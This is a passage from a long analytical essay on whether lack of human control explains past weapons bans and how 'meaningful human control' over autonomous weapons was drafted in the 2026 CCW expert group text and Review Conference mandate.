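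The example of the loitering munition partly supports each side. A commander who sends it over a busy road, knowing that it mistakes excavators for tanks, has made a decision that a court can judge. The software's errors should not excuse him, just as the inaccuracy of Martić's rockets did not excuse Martić. But if the munition attacks a bus because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed, there may be nobody to convict, as when a faulty fuse sends an ordinary shell off course. Anderson and Waxman argue that criminal trials are only one way to enforce the law, and that pressure on states and armed groups as a whole is more effective. They may be right, but that is little comfort to victims who want to know which person was responsible.

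Campaigners who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity or accountability do not need the mine ban as a precedent. Their objections would still apply even if historians found that governments gave up mines only because armies no longer wanted them.

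## Whether lack of control explains past weapons bans

The argument from precedent, unlike the objections about dignity and accountability, depends on history. If states gave up certain weapons partly because users could not control them, the weapons they banned should tend to be harder to control than the ones they kept. The record is mixed, since states have banned several weapons that soldiers could control well and still allow several that are hard to control.

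### Controllable weapons that states banned

In 1863 Russian engineers developed a small exploding bullet for use against ammunition wagons, and by 1867 they had a version that also exploded on soft tissue. Tsar Alexander II invited other governments to St Petersburg to renounce such bullets. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, counts nineteen states that joined the resulting declaration of 1868, giving up explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in wars among themselves. A rifleman had as much control over an exploding bullet as over an ordinary one. The reason given in the declaration, which the ICRC publishes, is that it is enough in war to disable enemy soldiers, and that weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go beyond that.

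The Hague conference of 1899 banned bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". Manufacturers made them by leaving the soft lead core exposed at the tip or by cutting the hard jacket around it. Finabel (2026), a European military cooperation body, reports that the wounds were large and jagged, and that the plain lead bullets of earlier decades also tended to expand. Britain wanted to keep expanding bullets for colonial wars. British and American delegates argued that armies would simply switch to larger calibres if the ban passed, but the majority found the suffering needless.

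Expanding bullets are in one respect easier to control than hard-jacketed ones, because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. Watts thinks the ban on them probably has an exception for hostage rescues for this reason. The delegates of 1899 banned expanding bullets because of what they did to the person they hit, even though their effects were better contained.

The CCW's first protocol, adopted in 1980, bans weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body. Surgeons can find a steel splinter on an X-ray but have to operate to search for a glass one. A grenade that scattered glass would be no harder to control than one that scattered steel. States agreed on this ban with little difficulty, and no army is known to have deployed such weapons widely.

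Blinding lasers are the clearest case of a ban that lack of control does not explain. The beam travels in a straight line at the speed of light, and few weapons give their users better control over aim and timing. Experts at ICRC meetings between 1989 and 1991 emphasised how severe and incurable the injury was. In 1995 the CCW's members banned the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but they allowed lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. An army may therefore use a laser to kill a soldier, but not one designed to blind him permanently. A writer in Just Security finds the ICRC's explanation for this difference unconvincing.

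Delegates also gave reasons other than suffering. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum written with Harvard's clinic, quotes several governments that spoke of protecting civilians. But the same conference was negotiating about mines, and at least one of the remarks, by Mexico, referred to both mines and lasers. The memorandum has better evidence that delegates worried about proliferation. The ICRC warned them that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. This worry about who would own the weapon is separate from whether an owner could control it.

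### Poorly controlled weapons that states kept

Anti-vehicle mines are still lawful, although they have no operator. Rockets that scatter over a kilometre are also lawful if armies fire them well away from civilians. Incendiary weapons came closer to a ban in the early 1930s, when Britain proposed forbidding their use and production. Every state at the League of Nations disarmament conference reportedly agreed, but the proposal lapsed when the conference failed. The 1980 CCW protocol only restricts these weapons.

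| Weapon | Control that the user lacks | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Light explosive bullets | Only recall, as with any bullet | Renounced in 1868 for wars among the parties |
| Expanding bullets | Only recall, as with any bullet | Banned in 1899 |
| Undetectable fragments | No more than with ordinary fragments | Banned in 1980 |
| Blinding lasers | None that matters | Use and transfer banned in 1995 |
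| Antipersonnel mines | Timing, decision | Banned in 1997 for parties to the treaty |
| Contagious agents | Containment, recall | Banned in 1972 |
| Anti-vehicle mines | Timing, decision | Lawful, with restrictions |
| Long-range unguided rockets | Aim | Lawful away from civilians |
| Incendiary bombs | Containment | Restricted near civilians |
| Nuclear missiles | Containment, recall | No ban that binds their owners |

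A lack of control is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban. States banned the first four weapons even though those weapons did not lack control, and no general ban covers the last four, which do lack some important kind of control.

This does not refute the claim that states banned certain weapons *partly* because users could not control them. Drink-driving causes many car crashes, although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The bans on bullets, fragments and lasers are also weak counterexamples, since they rest on the separate principle against unnecessary suffering, which mainly protects soldiers. Human Rights Watch never claimed that control explains every ban. The weapons at the bottom of the table are a stronger objection, because something other than control must have determined which uncontrolled weapons states were willing to give up.

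Comparing similar weapons is more informative than looking at the whole list. The Mine Ban Treaty allows a Claymore only if an operator detonates it, but control cannot explain why the treaty bans antipersonnel mines and not anti-vehicle mines, which can also detonate without an operator. Control mattered among the weapons that states were already willing to restrict, but other considerations seem to have determined which weapons those were.

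### Weapons that armies could do without

The most familiar rival explanation is that states give up weapons they do not need. Royse thought that the delegates of 1899 banned balloon bombing because it was useless to them. He wrote more generally that states restrict weapons roughly "in inverse proportion" to how effective they are.

Watts, an American law professor and army reserve lawyer, developed this idea into a theory. He went through attempts to regulate weapons from poison and the crossbow to nuclear bombs, and looked for features of the weapons themselves that made states accept or reject limits. He settled on six:

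- how effective the weapon is
- how novel it is
- how widely armies have deployed it
- whether military doctors can treat its wounds by their usual methods
- how far it threatens the existing military order
- how notorious it is with the public

In his view, effectiveness may matter most, and it includes the ability to reach enemies whom other weapons cannot. A flamethrower, for example, can reach soldiers around the corner of a bunker. That helps explain why states restricted incendiary weapons rather than banning them, despite the terrible burns they cause.

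Submarines fit the theory especially well. Britain, which had a large surface fleet to protect, argued for a complete ban in 1930, but Japan and others refused. Governments agreed instead that a submarine must put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in safety before sinking it. No major navy obeyed that rule in the Second World War.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof similarly compared bans that states had enacted with bans they had only attempted. She counted a ban as successful only if it came into being and limited the weapon's use. She identified eight traits that make success more likely. Several overlap with Watts's list, but she gives more weight to whether a weapon has substitutes. For example, an army that may not permanently blind its enemies can still dazzle them with a weaker laser, so it loses little. She found that most failed bans concerned weapons that were very effective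 and had no substitute at the time.

This explanation accounts for the different treatment of the two kinds of landmine better than control does. Watts cites a 1996 ICRC study that questioned the tactical value of antipersonnel mines because of the casualties, loss of flexibility and loss of local support that came with using them. Such studies did not deny the value of anti-vehicle mines. The recent withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty also support this explanation, since five governments left once they feared an invasion and wanted the mines again.

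However, it is hard to measure a weapon's usefulness independently of whether states gave it up. Watts treats chemical weapons as never having offered enough military advantage. Crootof thinks they had proved useful in many situations, and cites the success of the ban as evidence that states sometimes give up effective weapons. If two careful scholars can classify the same weapon in opposite ways, a theory based on effectiveness can probably fit almost any result.

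Low military value also explains why states were willing to agree to a ban, but not why anyone wanted one. Armies often abandon useless weapons without a treaty, as they did with the musket. Those who sought bans on mines and biological weapons must have had a further reason, and the danger of weapons that nobody controls may have been part of it.

### Victims, definitions and great powers

In 2020 the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines. They chose the earlier two because diplomats and campaigners often cite them, and because both succeeded, the laser campaign inside the CCW and the mine campaign outside it. For each campaign they examined how supporters described the problem, whom they recruited and put under pressure, and where the negotiations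 took place.

Most governments had long regarded mines as ordinary defensive weapons. Campaigners changed this view with figures from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs, and Princess Diana drew attention to the victims. Blinding lasers had no victims yet, but people could easily imagine going blind, and the ICRC showed photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Rosert and Sauer point out that autonomous weapons leave no characteristic wound, since a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine fired it. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the problem sound like science fiction.

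But public feeling has often failed to produce a ban. The American delegation to the Washington naval conference of 1922 received some 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraining submarines and 4,000 against, according to Watts, yet the treaty drafted there never entered into force. The explanation based on public feeling also partly overlaps with the one based on control, since mines had so many civilian victims partly because they have no operator.

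A ban is also easier to agree on when everyone can tell what it covers. Crootof argues that a precise definition lets states see what they are giving up and makes cheating easier to spot. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has a long annex on particular chemicals. The 1907 balloon declaration, by contrast, also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", and she suspects that this vagueness led fewer states to ratify it.

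Autonomy is much harder to define in this way. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, describes it as a function that almost any weapon could acquire and that nobody could detect from the outside. Observers disagree even about some existing systems. Crootof cites conflicting reports about the degree of autonomy of the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun.

Rosert and Sauer concluded that the campaign against autonomous weapons had copied its predecessors too closely. It relied on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, which might stop being true as sensors improve. They advised campaigners to argue from human dignity instead, and to seek a duty to keep weapons under human control rather than a ban on a category of weapons. The advice is sensible but goes a little beyond what the comparison can show. Both earlier campaigns succeeded, so we cannot tell from them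 whether failed campaigns had the same features. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their study does not establish how much each part of a campaign's strategy matters.

The interests of powerful states explain some of the remaining differences. In 1868 the Tsar may have feared an arms race in exploding bullets that Russia could not afford. The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven at first saw no such self-interest behind the 1868 conference, but later changed his mind. In 1995 some European governments wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding by any laser. The United States, which had resisted regulation for years, got a narrower ban that covered lasers designed to blind but not its other lasers.

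Great powers cannot always prevent a ban. Other states adopted the mine treaty without the United States, Russia or China, which remained free to use mines. The pressure against banning autonomous weapons is stronger. Sauer calls blinding lasers an "exotic niche capability", and thinks armies could find at least partial substitutes for mines and cluster munitions. He sees no comparable substitute for autonomy, which lets a weapon react faster than a remote operator and keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. The United States, China and Russia are all investing in it, and India sees a chance to catch up with them.

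### Are blinding lasers a good precedent?

Campaigners like the laser ban because states adopted it before anyone had used the weapon in war, and no state has used one since. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) replied to the Human Rights Watch memorandum by combining her list of factors with Watts's. She found that only one of the twelve factors on the joint list, public campaigning, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers were narrowly defined, replaceable and well understood even before anyone deployed them. Autonomous weapons are already in service, do some things no other weapon can, and may have uses nobody has thought of yet.

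In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his six criteria a year later and reached a milder verdict. He found signs of both tolerance of and resistance to regulation, but thought a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the near future.

These forecasts deserve limited weight. The lists come from a few famous cases, and neither author says how much each factor should count. One factor on Crootof's list is whether states are sufficiently committed to the ban, which comes close to predicting that states will adopt a ban if they want one. States' commitment can also change quickly. About five states called for a ban at the CCW meeting of May 2014, and by the time Sauer wrote, around thirty wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty.

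The list also includes inherent indiscriminateness, which Crootof defines as covering weapons whose effects nobody can control, so control matters in her account too. She objects that autonomous weapons, as armies use them now, are not inherently indiscriminate, and that general agreement that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate was not enough to get them banned.

### What caused a ban and what justified it

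Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this criticism. Its memorandum conceded that autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, are a broad class of weapons and might transform warfare. It concluded that these differences made a ban more urgent, while Crootof replied that they make a ban less likely to succeed. The two claims are compatible, since states may fail to adopt a ban even if they should.

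The argument from precedent is similarly ambiguous. It could be about what caused states to adopt a ban, what justified the ban, or what the text commits them to when a new weapon appears. The answers differ widely for the declaration of 1868. Russia's finances may have caused it, but states justified it by citing needless suffering. The text commits the parties only to renounce certain light projectiles in wars among themselves, and even that commitment has weakened, since several armies have widely deployed small exploding rounds for use against vehicles.

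The justification has lasted much better than the rule. In later agreements, states turned it into a general prohibition of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. That prohibition now binds every state as customary law, even if the Tsar's original motive was to save money.

The best reply to Royse and his successors is that a legal ground is a reason states give in public, and other states can hold them to it whatever their private motives. For example, a company might ban smoking in its offices to reduce its insurance premiums but tell staff that the ban protects their health. If asbestos is later found in the ceiling, the company can hardly justify ignoring it by saying that it never cared about their health.

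Lack of control can also be a reason for a ban without being sufficient on its own. Perhaps many governments accepted the mine ban only because mines were both uncontrolled and dispensable. If so, lack of control was a real reason for that ban and would also be a reason to restrict autonomous weapons, but governments that consider those weapons indispensable might not act on it.

However, the reply only works for reasons that states gave. States cited lack of control as a reason for banning biological and chemical weapons in the General Assembly resolution of 1969. The evidence is weaker for mines, because the preamble of the 1997 treaty describes maimed civilians and does not mention control. It is easier to hold the treaty's parties to the protection of civilians than to a belief that a person must decide on every attack. States banned blinding lasers mainly because of the injury they cause.

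States can also adopt a reason for a ban after they have agreed to it. Crootof observes that military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as prohibited because they are indiscriminate, rather than because a treaty forbids them. She thinks a ban can change how people judge a weapon. If so, the American air force manual that Human Rights Watch cited, which describes biological weapons as uncontrollable, is weak evidence of why states negotiated the 1972 convention. But it is good evidence of what the air force accepted when it wrote the manual, which may be more useful to anyone who wants to hold a government to its principles.

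The treaty texts commit states to very little beyond the weapons they name. A treaty's purpose helps lawyers interpret its terms, but it does not extend the treaty to weapons that the terms plainly exclude. A drone that hunts tanks is neither an antipersonnel mine nor a biological weapon, so a party to the treaties banning those weapons can buy one without breaking either treaty. Sweden recognised this problem in 1994. It believed that blinding lasers already violated international law, but still asked for a protocol because "a general principle does not suffice" to settle whether a new weapon is legal.

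Campaigners who cannot rely on the treaty's text or on governments' private motives can only appeal to consistency. A government that condemned mines because nobody decides when they go off should explain why it then buys weapons that strike without a person deciding when. But most governments did not give that reason in 1997, and one that still keeps anti-vehicle mines can answer that it never accepted the principle that a person must make that decision.

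## Turning human control into a treaty rule

Hardly any government argues that weapons should be free of human control. Even Russia, which opposes new rules, calls human control an important means of complying with the law. But a commander could not work out from this general agreement whether a munition may search a valley for ten minutes or ten hours. A treaty rule would have to settle that question, or at least establish who settles it.

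### Where the phrase came from

The British group Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013, in a paper on British policy. The government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 objected that the promise meant little until ministers explained what kind of control they had in mind, and it called for human control over individual attacks.

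That November it suggested three conditions to CCW delegates. The people who plan and launch an attack need enough information about the target area, why a particular object was proposed as a target, and the effects the weapon will have there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and launch the attack must be accountable for the result.

The requirement for a positive action is easy to meet, since launching a munition that then searches for targets for two hours would qualify. The information requirement is much harder to meet. A commander who knows a road well at noon may know nothing about the situation there by two o'clock, so this requirement implies a time limit, although Article 36 did not propose a figure.

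In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained why the phrase "meaningful human control" needed the word "meaningful". Without it, a state could claim to keep control by having an operator press a button whenever a computer displayed a target. They thought this gave the operator no more real control than leaving the machine to itself, and they used the word to exclude both.

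### The components that campaigners propose

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, the coalition it helped to found, divide control into three groups of components:

- Decision-making components concern the operator, who should understand the surroundings, know what the weapon might identify as a target, and have time to deliberate.
- Technological components are features of the weapon. It should be predictable and reliable, pass relevant information to the operator, and let a person intervene after activation.
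- Operational components limit how people use the weapon: for how long, over what area, against which types of target, and with how much time between the human legal assessment and the strike.

Most of these components correspond to a kind of control that users of mines, germs or drifting balloons lack. The ability to intervene lets the operator recall the weapon. Limits on duration reduce uncertainty about when it will strike, and limits on area and target type restore some control over aim. An operator who understands the situation and has time to think can decide whether to attack.

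Neither organisation claims that any single component is enough, and both accept that strength in one may help make up for weakness in another. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles gives its crew almost no time to deliberate, but most people would probably accept it because it fires at a narrow class of fast objects over open water. A weapon that targeted lorries on a motorway with the same few seconds of warning would be much harder to accept. The list shows a reviewer what to examine, but a court could not apply it without also knowing how much of one component makes up for too little of another.

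One of the bans in the proposed treaty is based on a lack of human control. The treaty would also require users of the weapons that stay lawful to keep control of them, so an army could break it with a permitted weapon, for instance by letting the weapon run for a day in a city.

### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC reached a similar position but relies less on the word "control". Since 2021 it has recommended banning both autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would also keep these weapons away from places where civilians are present, and require human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

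In a working paper for the August 2026 session of the Group of Governmental Experts, ICRC (2026) recommended limiting these other weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. Other objects may become military objectives because of their location or use, such as a bridge in a particular place or a school that soldiers have moved into. A sensor can recognise a tank by its shape, but a school's shape doesn't show whether soldiers are inside. The restriction would therefore exclude the targets that require the most interpretation.

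The table matches the proposals to the kinds of control that autonomous weapons may take away.

| Proposal | Control it addresses | What the user still cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain | Aim, and containment if the payload spreads | Ordinary errors in a well-understood weapon |
| Ban weapons that target people | Decision and aim | What happens to people inside a targeted vehicle |
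| Allow only military objectives by nature | Aim | Which tank the weapon hits, and whether its crew is surrendering |
| Limit duration | Timing | The exact moment within the permitted period |
| Limit area and scale | Aim and containment | Where in the area each strike falls |
| Require supervision | Decision | Whether the supervisor will notice a mistake |
| Require a means of deactivation | Recall | Whether the signal will get through |

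None of these proposals would require a person to approve each target. The ban on targeting people avoids the problem for human targets by ruling them out, and a person can supervise a weapon without having chosen anything it attacks. The ICRC answers that tight limits allow a person to judge a specific attack in advance. If the munition that searched 50 square kilometres searched only two, with traffic equally dense, it would inspect eight civilian vehicles instead of 200. In an area without tanks, the chance of it hitting a civilian vehicle would fall from 87 per cent to about 8. The commander could also look at those two square kilometres before launch.

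This is persuasive as long as the period is short. A small area offers little protection over several hours, because traffic keeps passing through it. The ICRC has not proposed a maximum in minutes or square kilometres, whereas the 1996 mines protocol sets exact deadlines for scattered mines to deactivate themselves. Any single figure would be too strict at sea or too lax in a town, but without one the commander who wants to use the weapon also judges whether the limits are tight enough.

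### "Meaningful", "appropriate" and "context-appropriate"

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has rightly explained that no single level suits every weapon and every use, and campaigners would mostly agree. But the state using the weapon determines what is appropriate, and it might conclude that very little judgment is appropriate once the weapon is in the air.

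The choice between "judgment" and "control" also matters. An officer can exercise judgment a week before an attack by approving a target profile, and an engineer can do so years earlier. "Control" suggests that somebody can still affect what happens. This is why the American delegation prefers "judgment", and why campaigners worry about a rule that mentions only judgment.

A domestic standard is also easy to change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. By late September the government had not published a new version, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

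The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to combine the two approaches in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which has both nouns and a flexible adjective. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, lists questions he put to delegates in 2025, including whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. If it does, the commander who launches a two-hour search may already have met the requirement.

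Delegates were still debating the phrase that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). At the same session, 42 states declared the chair's draft a good enough basis for negotiations.

In 2026 the phrase changed again, to "control and human judgment". "Human" now comes after "control", so a reader could take the control to be technical, such as software that switches a weapon off at the edge of a permitted area. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

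"Meaningful" has one advantage over the alternative terms. It implies a minimum level of control, so other governments can object if a state's control falls below it. But the word does not specify what that minimum is. A treaty that required "appropriate" judgement and limited the duration and area of every search would restrict armies more than one that required only "meaningful" control.

### Which weapons the September 2026 text covers

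The group finished its three-year task in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but its report is dated 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. The report contains "elements" for a future instrument, and paragraph 25 describes the weapons they apply to.

A lethal autonomous weapon system, in this description, combines weapons and technological components and "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript of the last afternoon, the chair stated for the record that "is capable of" applies to everything after it. The description covers systems for what they can do, regardless of the purpose they were designed for. Delegates had considered and rejected tests based on purpose or primary function. This avoided the problem that the word "designed" has caused in the Mine Ban Treaty, where a manufacturer's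 intention can put a dangerous mine outside the ban.

The description excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out determine the timing and either the specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group they have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A category like "armoured vehicles" does not count, because the system would then determine which objects in the category to attack.

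The definition covers a munition that searches for any tank in a valley, but it may not cover one sent against a column that a commander has already found. An attack falls outside the definition only if people have kept enough control over both aim and timing. This is a sensible way to draw the line, though it depends heavily on what counts as one formation. An officer could describe every vehicle in an enemy brigade as a group he had identified, and send weapons to look for them across a district.

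### What the text requires

Paragraph 36 deals with control. In her statement of 1 September for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty listed what the draft then contained:

- oversight by a "responsible chain of command"
- limits on what the system may attack, where, for how long, how often and on what scale
- a guarantee that the system cannot alter its own targets or mission unless a person does so
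- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the system

Most of this remained in the text after the final night. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, reports that the adopted elements include responsible human command, suitable limits on scale, target type, duration and area, and the ability to stop or neutralise the weapon where feasible. Under these elements, states should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much, and responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to a machine.

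These limits are close to those the ICRC proposed, but the qualifications are important. "Where feasible" could excuse an army whose weapon has no radio link because the enemy is jamming it, and armies most want autonomous weapons when their communications are jammed.

The bigger losses concern predictability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or design and development. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a Washington Post investigation, adds that the two delegations removed a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack.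 They spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors on the last day, each with about ten legal experts, while smaller delegations had about half as many.

Part of the idea remained when the chair presented the report a week later. He mentioned a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the session transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The ICRC had asked for effects that users can understand, predict and explain, but the group kept only "understand". A user who understands that a weapon's behaviour is erratic might satisfy this wording, though that reading would be hard to defend.

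### A reason to prohibit or a way to comply?

Campaigners treat a lack of human control as a sufficient reason for a ban. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) moved away from that position over two years of drafting. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 draft that would have prohibited systems solely for operating without context-appropriate human control and judgement.

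The draft had changed by December 2025. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that such judgement and control "is needed to ensure" compliance with the law, and its prohibitions apply to systems that cannot comply. The following month, the chair moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the section on specific obligations (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). The move made control look more like a duty in its own right, though its purpose was still to ensure compliance with the law.

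The September text keeps this structure. The chair described "control and human judgment" as a requirement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch also reads the text as making human control and judgement necessary for compliance and as restricting systems that cannot comply. Human control is therefore a means of ensuring compliance in this text, and its absence is not an independent ground for prohibition. A lack of control can lead to a prohibition only indirectly, when a weapon is so uncontrollable that nobody could use it lawfully. The general rules against indiscriminate weapons already prohibit such a weapon.

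The difference would matter for an accurate autonomous weapon, such as a tank-hunting munition. Under the 2024 draft, a state could not use the munition without human control even if the weapon never made a mistake. The state can argue under the September text that a reliable sensor ensures compliance and that little further control is necessary. The American argument that control is a means and not an end has largely prevailed, at least for now.

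Türkiye went further on the last afternoon, stating for the record that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control. It understands "must" in the text as restating each state's existing obligations. Other states did not have to accept this interpretation, but it shows how little a government may think it has conceded by joining the consensus.

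The text has some value for campaigners. States with very different policies have agreed that control involves limits on time, area and targets, and a means of stopping the weapon. This is much more specific than anything they had agreed before. Negotiators of a later treaty could turn those measures into obligations without having to devise them.

### What governments wanted in November

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, a meeting held about every five years. They had to decide what to do with the elements. The United States and seven other countries had submitted competing proposals, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the eventual decision.

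| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

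The American paper of 4 November argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The paper is right about speed, because a protocol takes years to enter into force. But a government can abandon a non-binding document at once, and the Pentagon's directive shows how quickly a voluntary standard can come up for revision.

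Russia was more categorical. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but it wanted the forms and methods of that control "left up to states to decide". Under that approach, a treaty could mention human control and still leave each state free to define it. Russia also warned that taking the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive".

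Peru's ambassador chaired the committee that handled autonomous weapons, and he spoke more as its chair than for his government, which had called for a ban for years. In September he told delegates that the committee's work contributed to the clarification and "progressive development" of the law. Diplomats use "progressive development" to mean making new rules. The phrase became one of the main points of dispute because Russia and the United States would rather the committee explained existing rules.

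European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in asking for a protocol within a year, and argued that states should deal with the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating the discussion. Austria had complained in September that a few delegations made fundamental changes at the last minute, and that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Britain was more cautious and wanted a mandate that kept the September consensus and could "command broad support", which in practice meant the support of the United States. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, looked for a compromise.

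China welcomed the September report and asked for a mandate acceptable to everybody. In its last detailed statement, from 2024, Japan favoured effective rules over legally binding ones and insisted that all countries with advanced technology take part.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The best account of the final days is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He wants a treaty and is openly irritated, and some of his reporting comes from hallway conversations, but he records the changes to the text closely.

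Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and the conference never adopted one. A clear majority still supported the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 earlier in the week, but by Thursday evening delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark wording that not everyone has accepted. The text by then included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol".

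On Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is already a framework to which states add protocols. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft contained a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions allowing him to agree to any negotiations. By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

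The loss of "negotiate", which has drawn most of the commentary, may matter less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's own initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted a binding convention five years later. Unlike the Geneva mandate, however, that committee's mandate specified a convention. The more serious concessions in Geneva were dropping "protocol", which would have made the result binding on states that joined, and "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have ensured that the result included such rules.

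### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The Group of Governmental Experts now has two years to write an instrument, without deciding its legal status in advance. The Group is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. It will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, it will recommend what form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

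The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will report on progress to the parties that November. The ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700. The parties also agreed to hire one more full-time official to support the convention's work.

The old mandate, which the parties recalled in UNODA (2025), was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The new mandate is to write the instrument itself, which is a small step forward. The conference also endorsed the elements that the group had adopted in September. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reprinted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate"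 and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

Both reactions are reasonable. Delegates will start from elements that the whole conference has endorsed, while their earlier drafts were only provisional. But the group has to adopt its report by consensus, so any state that objected to a protocol in November can object again in 2028. The ICRC pointed out before the conference that the group had not agreed on the content of specific bans or limits. The ICRC's two proposed bans, on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people, are still missing from the text, and the new mandate does not require anyone to add them.

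### How many states want a treaty?

Three counts from the autumn of 2026 differ because they measure different things. In early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its 128 parties.

During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots put the number of states at 98. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, slightly overstates the count, which Jurist describes as covering states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government open to a binding protocol may still prefer something else, or may lose interest if the United States stays away. Even so, the count suggests that opponents of negotiations were a fairly small minority.

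The largest count of supporting states comes from the General Assembly. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a draft resolution calling on the parties to the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was among those abstaining. Many of the 163 are not parties to the CCW, and voting for a resolution commits a government to very little. They also did not have to say what the instrument should contain. The vote is strong evidence of general opinion, but the states in favour did not promise to ratify a treaty.

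### Consensus and the route outside

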